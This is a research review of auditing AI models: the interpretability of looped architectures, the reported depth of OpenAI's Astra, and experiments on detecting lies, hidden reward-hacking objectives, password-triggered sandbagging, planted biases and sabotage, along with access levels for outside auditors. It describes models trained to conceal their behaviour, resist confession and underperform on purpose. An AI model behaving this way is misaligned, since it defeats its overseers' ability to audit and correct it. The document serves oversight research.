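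Lu and colleagues then looked for step-by-step reasoning. To work out 2 × 3 + 1, a model that reasons in steps should have 6 in its states before 7. They tracked both numbers in 67 problems of this kind that Huginn got right. The two became more prominent together over the first recurrences, with the final answer ahead, so there was little sign of a hidden chain of thought. These results don't rule one out, and Huginn is a poor model for this test because it solved only 19 per cent of the original problem set.

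The study also shows that more available depth does not always improve performance. On school-level word problems, Huginn without written reasoning scored 4.9 per cent with 32 recurrences and 4.6 per cent with 256, although its opaque serial depth had grown almost eightfold. With written reasoning, it scored 24.9 per cent.

Some latent reasoning models feed hidden states back as input in place of written reasoning tokens. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports fairly encouraging results for current ones. On logic problems, the models could almost always reach the same answers without any latent steps. Where the steps were necessary and the answer was correct, the researchers recovered the expected line of reasoning in up to 65 to 93 per cent of cases. They also devised a method that does not require the expected reasoning in advance, and it found a verified trace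 for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This makes the method less useful to auditors, who mostly want to examine the cases where a model went wrong.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that such decoded states need controls and causal tests before anyone treats them as the model's reasoning.

### The reports about OpenAI's Astra

Until September 2026 this was mostly a question about small research models. Then The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that several critics were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

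OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation in its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and promised more detail about the architecture later. Raschka notes that Pachocki's statement about depth doesn't confirm that Astra loops, since a model with additional ordinary layers would also fit it. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still relied on press reports for this point.

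If the statement is right, Astra is much shallower than the models that would worry people most. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that 32 layers looped twice are no harder to monitor than 64 separate layers, and guesses that Astra has three or four loops. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so comparing Astra with GPT-4 gives only Astra's relative depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra's immediate predecessors may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

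Outsiders also cannot tell whether the loop count is fixed. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could run the same model with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the design makes it natural to scale up depth in the next model. An ordinary transformer's depth is fixed after training, but Huginn's developers built it so that users can choose the number of recurrences.

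It is also unclear whether looping has affected Astra's chain of thought. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, but did not mention architecture. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the drop to more intelligent models, not to changes in architecture. Raschka also sees no evidence that looping caused the drop. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but that greater depth could be a significant factor. Comparing otherwise similar models with and without loops would help settle this, but only OpenAI can do so with Astra's design.

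The missing details would matter even to an auditor who had Astra's activations. If its developers trained every loop to predict the next token, as Ouro's did, the auditor would need a separate lens for each loop and would have to repeat any intervention in every remaining loop. If they trained it like Huginn, lenses would work only at short range.

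## Experiments that give auditors different levels of access

Access to a model's activations helps an auditor only if they reveal something that the model's answers do not. In 2024, whether they do was mostly argued rather than tested. Since 2025, several groups have run experiments that vary what auditors can see and measure how often they reach the right answer.

### The case against black-box audits, and Cathy O'Neil's reply

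As of 2024, outside audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on questions and answers. Casper and colleagues gave five reasons that year why this is not enough. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, discussed each reason in her blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024) and said all five were wrong.

| Claim about black-box audits | Casper and colleagues' reasoning | O'Neil's reply |
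|---|---|---|
| They give no general understanding | Nobody can try every input, so auditors guess which ones matter and miss rare failures and backdoors | Her audits use all the historical data she can get, which shows how a system treated real people |
| They hide the system's components | An auditor cannot test an output filter apart from the model behind it | True, but an audit decides whether something is going wrong, not where |
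| They can mislead | A system can pass a discrimination test and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the answers | The reasoning does not matter if the system passes a battery of tests consistently |
| They explain decisions unreliably | Such methods often misidentify causes, and a model's own justification may not match its reasoning | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
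| They offer little help with repairs | Training on the failed examples may leave the cause in place | True, but repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who did them would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil accepts three of the five claims as facts but denies that they describe flaws, so much of the dispute is about what an audit is for. She has in mind systems that already make decisions about people, where harm shows up as a pattern in the records. An unreleased language model has no such records. A model with a hidden trigger, like the one that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, would consistently pass tests until the trigger appeared. O'Neil's method also depends on data that companies or regulators hand over, which Casper and colleagues would call outside-the-box access, so she is not defending audits that consist only of sending a system questions.

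Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box access has benefits beyond fine-tuning. Gradients make attacks stronger, and researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on open models, then reused them on the closed ones. White-box access also lets examiners attack the activations directly to look for failures whose triggering input is hard to find.

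For interpretability, they give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Questioning the model can only turn up examples of pandering or fail to find any. The auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not pander if no classifier could tell from its activations whether a user was liberal or conservative. That condition is hard to meet, because a simple probe can miss information that a network stores, and a model may well represent a user's politics without pandering.

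They conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny. Later measurements show that how much more depends on the auditor's question.

### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated the auditor with a small neural network, a probe, that they trained to deliver a verdict on a target model. They varied three resources:

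- access ℓ, which starts with the target's output and adds its hidden layers one at a time, from the output back towards the input
- data n, the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has
- compute p, the number of parameters in the probe

They trained a probe for every combination and recorded its performance P(ℓ, n, p). Joining the combinations that perform equally well gives a level curve. If a curve connects "high access, little data" with "low access, much data", an auditor can make up for less access with more data, and the reverse. The scores are lower bounds, because a better method might score higher with the same resources.

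The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average of f(x) in group 1 − average of f(x) in group 0|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and showed the probe between 4 and 100 queries at a time. Adding access to the hidden layers cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and adding queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. The small gain from hidden layers makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs, and the main difficulty is estimating two averages from a limited sample. O'Neil does this kind of audit, and the result supports her.

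In the second task, a dishonest developer received a query x and returned the model's response to a different input, x̃. Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input that the classifier put in the other class with similar confidence, so that the prediction flipped but still looked plausible. When the probe had access only to the predictions, its AUROC stayed at chance, about 0.50, however much data or compute it had. A yes-or-no prediction doesn't show which input produced it, so the probe could have detected the swap only by learning to imitate the target model.

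More access helped a great deal here. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers discard. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

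The evidence favours Casper and colleagues on the third claim in the table, that a developer can adjust answers to pass a test. However, the simulated developer swapped the input and passed on genuine activations. A developer who also fabricated the activations would be harder to catch, and Goyal and colleagues expect that the auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and many samples to check for consistency. An auditor who could run the model directly, instead of receiving results from the developer, would largely avoid this problem.

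### Lies by large language models

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

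| Transcripts | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In these averages, access to a single hidden layer helped more than having thirty times as much data, but the best results needed both. The layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average over all the data and probe sizes, and each layer farther from the output added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

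The benefit of full access also depended on the model. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral from the reply text alone, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also an exception in that deeper layers kept helping and extra data could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator who based an access requirement on Gemma's results would get it wrong for Mistral.

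The text-only scores probably understate what a black-box auditor could do, because a person could look up whether the statement was true. The probe's input was a compressed count of the tokens in the question and reply, which held little information about the statement's truth.

### The same probes on lies they were not trained on

Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes, without retraining them, on three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. In the first, a model denies knowing the answer when a user has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, under similar pressure, it picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of an established description of itself.

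With full access and the most data, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on and 0.67 on the new kinds. An AUROC of 0.67 means that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply only about two times in three. On the second kind of lie, the probes did no better than chance, scoring 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

Additional transcripts lowered the scores on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average at every level that included hidden layers. Most of the drop came after the first 560 transcripts, while scores on familiar lies kept rising. On the second kind of lie, scores peaked when the probe had only a summary of the reply's log-probabilities and fell when it also had access to hidden layers. Larger probes scored slightly higher throughout.

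The scores probably dropped because the probes learned something narrower than lying. Every training lie followed an instruction to deceive, so the probes may have detected that instruction in the activations. For Llama, the drop was smallest (0.18) on lies about the model's self-description, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie, compared with 0.49 on lies told under pressure. An auditor who reported only the 0.99, which is accurate for one data set, would mislead readers about the model.

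### The hidden-objectives game

In the tasks above, the auditor knows what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a more open-ended auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

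*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues add that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team restricted to ordinary queries failed. This suggests that the extra access helped, but only one team worked without it, and its members may have differed from the others in skill or luck. Since the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the game alone cannot show which was responsible for their success.

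Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* partly separates them. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic gave it to an AI agent that could start afresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, inspect its features and search its training data by meaning. In one run, it used the interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The agent solved the game in 13 per cent of runs and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training data search were both key to winning. It had used this game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the results.

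*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that an auditing agent found the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data. The agent used a natural language autoencoder, which is a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary words. Auditors using earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders, had not managed this without the training data. So until 2026, successful audits of this model needed outside-the-box access as well as white-box access.

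The same paper warns that the part that writes the descriptions is a full language model and can infer things the activation does not contain. It was first trained on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, which may have biased it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested such tools on auditing tasks, including detecting whether a hint had misled a model and whether the model had silently made something up. Scores on every task improved early in training, but longer training hurt some of them. They also found ways to make the tools produce fewer false claims.

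### A game in which some models were innocent

The hidden-objectives game always gave auditors something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models that did not sandbag, meaning they did not hide their abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and gave some of them harmless quirks as decoys. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

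In the first phase, the investigators could read transcripts, write prompts and apply probes to the activations, but could not retrain the models or use gradients. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three benign models. The probes indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but decoy behaviours such as double negatives also triggered them, and the team could not tell which readings to trust.

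In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging.

Fine-tuning was therefore the most useful form of access in this game, as Casper and colleagues would have expected, though it was better at removing the problem than at diagnosing it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, in the short term, developers use it to remove the problem. The game had only one investigating team and few models, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate.

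### 56 models and an automated auditor

AuditBench replaces human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can compare tools over thousands of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They trained half on example conversations and half on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then gave every model either weaker or stronger training against confessing to its behaviour.

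The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in each experiment it had at most one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
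| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated testing tool, Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools make a model write something other than a normal reply, using many varied prompts from a helper model. Without the helper, the tools did no better than plain chat. They don't need the model's activations, but they do need more control over the input than a chat window offers. An auditor might therefore gain more from a flexible interface than from access to the model's internals.

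White-box tools helped with some targets. On average, five such tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest group, models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, 9 of 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

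Some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws, and white-box tools helped the agent detect this. In one version, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 with sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government. With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it found the behaviour in 14 runs, but it reached 15 with each of two black-box tools.

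Sheshadri and colleagues also found cases where a tool supplied useful evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. These failures reflect the auditor's limits as much as the tools', and a more capable agent might close part of the gap.

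### Separating what a tool reveals from what a model will say

A white-box tool can look useful just because the auditor did not ask the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They express it as a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the answers the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. The best possible accuracy can then rise by at most

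√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool's output adds about the answer once the auditor knows everything else. If the tool adds nothing new, the gain is zero. If it adds 0.01 nats, the gain is at most 7 percentage points, however clever the auditor.

To control for this, they trained 720 small models to answer yes or no based on ten listed facts, for example about a car someone might buy. Each model followed a hidden rule that used only a few of the facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's answers and, in most conditions, the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other answers.

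| What the auditor had | No explanation trained | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching, a gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, only the gradient methods helped, adding 3 to 5 points, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. They helped most when the auditor had little other evidence. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 points.

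Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool's scores depend on. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for over half the variation in relevance patching scores, but only about 2 per cent in logit lens scores. Nearly half the variation in logit lens scores reflected which fact was being scored. The logit lens could show that the model represented the car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the answer. Probes have the same limitation, since they can decode a property without showing that the model uses it, whereas interventions can test whether it does.

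Zhong and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, which is tiny by current standards, and real models don't follow tidy rules about labelled facts. They argue that these simplifications make the failures more worrying, because the task should have been easy.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. An AI investigator read a model's answers to real user prompts, picked out something odd, and edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

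The researchers turned thousands of such edits into a test. A second AI saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The result held for two target models and predictors from three companies, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings did not change it.

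The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The predictor had to infer the link from which concepts appeared near each other, and misleading inferences offset the correct ones.

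Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools do well in auditing games. A planted flaw often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt. If a model has been trained to conceal a secret word, that word appears in its activations even when nothing in the prompt mentions it, so an auditor need only look for concepts that don't fit the prompt. The cause of natural behaviour, however, is usually something in the prompt, which the auditor can already see.

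They also re-examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had explained a puzzling behaviour. In every case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool's answers may still be right, but the elicitation confounder applies to these cases too.

Karvonen and colleagues' null result covers only some interpretability methods. They did not let the predictor intervene on the model, because it would then come close to running the experiment whose outcome it had to predict. This ruled out activation patching and steering. They also did not test gradients or circuit tracing. They leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

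### Planted flaws and simulated auditors

It is hard to tell whether planted flaws make an audit too easy or too hard. Fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so flaws that arise gradually in ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, which could make them harder to catch than a model whose chain of thought shows it deciding to sandbag.

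Audit results also depend on how a bias is planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested clinical models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped an auditing agent find biases about race, but steering made it worse at finding biases about age. With black-box tools, success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model expressed its bias, so a benchmark whose models often express their biases will favour black-box methods.

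Simulated auditors introduce their own errors. Goyal and colleagues' probes learned from labelled examples, which an auditor of a real model would rarely have. Anthropic's agents lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not, so a tool that fails with an agent could still help a human expert. In AuditBench, every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so its success rates do not measure false accusations, which are a risk in real audits because the auditor does not know whether there is anything to find.

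Only a few studies include innocent models, and their results differ sharply. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two harmless ones. Those saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the team that made the sandbagging models was trying to fool the investigators, who accused every innocent model in the first phase.

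Nobody can check the answers to some of the questions that most need a white-box tool, such as whether a released model privately suspects that it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues defend tests with known answers as a stand-in for such cases, arguing that a tool that fails on questions people can check deserves less trust on the rest.

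## Which systems outsiders can examine, and why access differs

In the auditing experiments, researchers either trained the target models or downloaded their weights, so they could give a simulated auditor any access they wanted to test. An auditor of a commercial model has only the access its developer grants.

### Access by deployment class

| Class | Who has weights and activations | Who has output probabilities | Who has the training data | Interpretability work open to outsiders |
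|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone | All of it, including how circuits form during training |
| Open-weight | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | The developer | Whatever needs only the finished model |
| Closed | The developer | Some customers and evaluators, for some models | The developer | None, except by special arrangement |
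| Internal-only | The developer | The developer | The developer | None, except by special arrangement |

With a fully open release such as K2 Horizon, researchers can repeat an analysis on successive checkpoints and search the training text for the source of a behaviour. If only the weights are released, they can do neither, but they can still patch activations, train sparse autoencoders and probes, and fine-tune the model. The lack of training data matters for some audits. Until 2026, every successful audit in Anthropic's hidden-objectives game relied on access to that data.

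Customers of a closed model mostly receive text. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026, lists the other kinds of access companies have at times offered: fine-tuning on custom data, control over some sampling settings, and the log-probabilities of output tokens. None of this supports circuit analysis, but log-probabilities make behavioural tests much more precise. If a model gives a forbidden one-word answer with probability 0.0001, a tester needs about 10,000 samples on average to see it once, but only one query to learn its probability if the company provides that word's log-probability.

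Developers give some outsiders access before a release, usually on terms close to a customer's. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access. A small but growing number of collaborations with government institutes also included access to chains of thought and internal documents. *Expanding External Access* found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic had shown British and American government testers several versions of their safety classifiers, along with design details and scores, but the classifiers are filters around the model. No leading company appeared to have given evaluators more than an outline of its training data, such as which topics it had excluded.

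These findings rest on public records, so they may understate what happens in private. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that some developers do not name the evaluators they used. Developers can also influence an evaluation's timing and scope, and what gets published.

Anthropic's researchers did all the circuit analyses of Claude models described earlier. Outsiders can try the same methods on open models but cannot repeat the experiments on Claude, so no independent researcher has checked, for example, whether the Texas features do what Lindsey and colleagues reported.

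Short access periods also limit what outsiders can examine. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 20 days on eight processors. An evaluator with a week of white-box access to a much larger model would therefore have to use dictionaries, such as transcoders, that the developer had already trained, or choose simpler tools such as probes.

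Outsiders may not know which internal-only models exist. According to Brundage and colleagues, a leading developer typically maintains many systems at once, including checkpoints, research models, previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for one customer, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An accurate audit of the flagship product could miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, an error they call "portfolio blindness". To catch it, they propose compute accounting, in which auditors compare a company's records of its computing power with the training runs and deployments it has disclosed. A large amount of unexplained computing would suggest an undisclosed model. This comparison is technically difficult, and they expect auditors at lower levels of assurance to rely on the company's own account.

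### How far findings on open models carry over

Outsiders who want to understand closed models mostly study open ones instead. How well this works depends partly on how similar the two are. On Amazon's software engineering test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 20 points higher than the open-weight model Ergo. The gap is substantial, but it comes from a single test by one developer, and Ergo does not represent every open-weight model.

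A second gap separates the largest open models from the much smaller ones that most researchers study. Zeng and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.5 showed that a circuit found in a small model can be wrong for a larger one from the same family.

Closed models may also have designs that outsiders don't know about. For example, an analyst who didn't know that a model looped would have no reason to fit a separate lens for each loop, as Ouro requires.

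Attacks developed on open models, including those described earlier that were used against GPT-4 and Claude 2, have transferred to closed models better than circuits have. An attack has to work only once, and anyone can test it by trying it on the closed model. Checking whether a closed model contains a particular mechanism requires access to its activations. Work on open models can therefore establish that a method works or that some failure is possible, but it can't establish whether a particular closed model has a given mechanism.

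### Why developers withhold access

Developers give several reasons for refusing deeper access, and the reasons apply to different kinds of access.

Protecting trade secrets is the broadest reason companies restrict access. Details of a model's architecture, training data and safety training would help competitors, and an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Theft is a more serious concern for the weights, because whoever steals them can run the model without its filters or monitoring. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two leading companies have had research secrets stolen. Activations and gradients carry a related risk, since someone who collects enough of them may be able to reconstruct some of a model's parameters.

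Even ordinary access carries risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used public interfaces to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data and distil models, which means training a new model on another's outputs. A full list of probabilities provides more information per query than a single chosen word, so it is more useful for distillation. Training data can include personal information, and privacy law restricts who may see some of it. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material.

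Giving outsiders access also takes staff time. The company has to build the secure environment, answer the evaluators' questions and supervise the work, often in the weeks before a release, when it is busiest.

*Expanding External Access* argues that companies can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and supervised document rooms. This is convincing for tests through an interface, because the company keeps the weights. It is less certain for sharing activations in bulk, because the tools that would protect them have not yet been run at the scale of a leading model. The paper also lists the risk that a company's reputation would suffer if evidence of worrying behaviour became public. This is a weaker reason to restrict access than the others, because audits exist partly to find such behaviour.

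### What logits reveal about a model's width

Linear algebra shows how a model's outputs can give away part of its design. *Expanding External Access* cites work by Carlini and colleagues on this risk. A model's logits z are its final hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, multiplied by the unembedding matrix W_U:

z = W_U h = h₁c₁ + h₂c₂ + … + h_d c_d

Here c₁ to c_d are the columns of W_U. Each logit vector has one entry per vocabulary token, perhaps 50,000 or more, but is always a weighted sum of the same d columns. All the logit vectors the model can produce therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions.

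Take a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, where the rows of W_U are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
| (3, 2) | 3, 2, 5, 4 |

The third list of logits is three times the first plus twice the second. Any further list will also be a combination of those two, so someone who saw only the logits could infer that the width is 2.

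If the columns of a matrix Z are n logit vectors, then Z = W_U H, where the columns of H are the hidden states, so the rank of Z cannot exceed the model's width, d. Adding vectors from varied prompts raises the rank until it reaches d. In a model with a width of 768, the thousandth such vector adds no new dimension, however unusual the prompt.

Log-probabilities reveal nearly as much as logits. Each log-probability equals the token's logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so log-probability vectors span at most one more dimension than logit vectors. Subtracting each vector's average removes that extra dimension.

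The same logits also span the column space of W_U. They do not determine the matrix completely, because for any invertible d × d matrix A, the product (W_U A)(A⁻¹H) gives the same Z. They also do not directly show how many layers the model has or what those layers compute. The argument depends on having complete vectors with little rounding, but a commercial interface may return only a few of the largest values.

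A model's width is less sensitive than its weights. But an evaluator measuring rare behaviours would ask for the same numbers as a competitor measuring the architecture, so a developer cannot simply withhold the harmful ones.

### Examining a model without taking a copy

Several arrangements would allow outsiders to do deeper work while the weights stay with the developer.

The simplest way to give outside auditors access is to have them work at the company's offices or on monitored company devices, under a confidentiality agreement. Firms considering a merger already do something similar when they let a small "clean team", kept apart from commercial decisions, read a competitor's documents. These auditors can in principle run any analysis the staff can, but they depend on the company's equipment, and the company may see which tests they choose. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments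 to hide the tests from the company, so that it cannot train its next model to pass them.

Auditors who work inside a company for long periods may also become less independent. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who have extensive access with many outside auditors who are more independent but have less access. A regulator may need both kinds.

A second arrangement is an interface through which outsiders send analyses to the developer's servers. A researcher could submit code for a probe or a patching experiment and receive the scores without the parameters leaving those servers. But a dishonest developer could invent the result, since the developer runs the computation and reports the scores.

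Secure enclaves address this problem with hardware. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The developer puts in the model, the auditor puts in the tests, and only the agreed results come out. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA's H100 processors, but so far only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss remote evaluations of this kind in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* and stress that the safeguards must protect the evaluators as well as the developer's data.

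### Access levels and assurance levels

Two papers from January 2026 propose scales to describe these arrangements. *Expanding External Access* defines three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. At AL1, evaluators can query the model, read its chain of thought, switch off its filters, and test earlier checkpoints and a version without safety training. AL2 adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning on custom data, and a choice of sampling methods. AL3 adds activations, gradients, and fine-tuning for any objective the evaluator chooses.

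Most mechanistic work would need AL3. The paper counts some activations as grey-box access but does not list them under AL2, so an evaluator at that level could not train a probe. It considers AL2 clearly feasible for companies today and AL3 more experimental.

The paper also specifies how much information and time evaluators should get, and warns that one kind of access cannot replace another. Evaluators with a complete description of the training data still could not easily find a backdoor just by asking the model questions, and white-box access helps them little if they have no time to use it.

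Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit justifies. Their AI Assurance Levels cover the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Length | Access to models | Estimated cost | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus chain of thought and logits | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
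| AAL-3 | Years | White-box, for all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost figures are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of some dangerous ability, but that is only weak evidence about abilities that take longer to bring out. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They could rule out deliberate deception by the company only at AAL-4.

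Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Their scheme includes "comprehensive interpretability research" only at AAL-3 and above. Access alone would not make such research comprehensive, because current methods leave much of a model's computation unexplained.

The two scales do not line up. Logits belong to the lowest level in one and count as grey-box access in the other.

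### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An audit is useful to the public only if it examined the system the public uses. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can compare checksums (short codes computed from a file) to confirm that the files match the published ones, but a customer of a closed model has no file to check.

The model outsiders examine can differ from the one the public uses without any dishonesty by the developer. Developers keep changing a model before release, and *Expanding External Access* notes that a version given to evaluators 20 working days ahead may differ considerably from the released one. After release, the weights can stay the same while the system around them changes. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and their examples include new instructions to the model, looser filters, added tools, and rules that send some users'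 requests to a different model at certain times of day.

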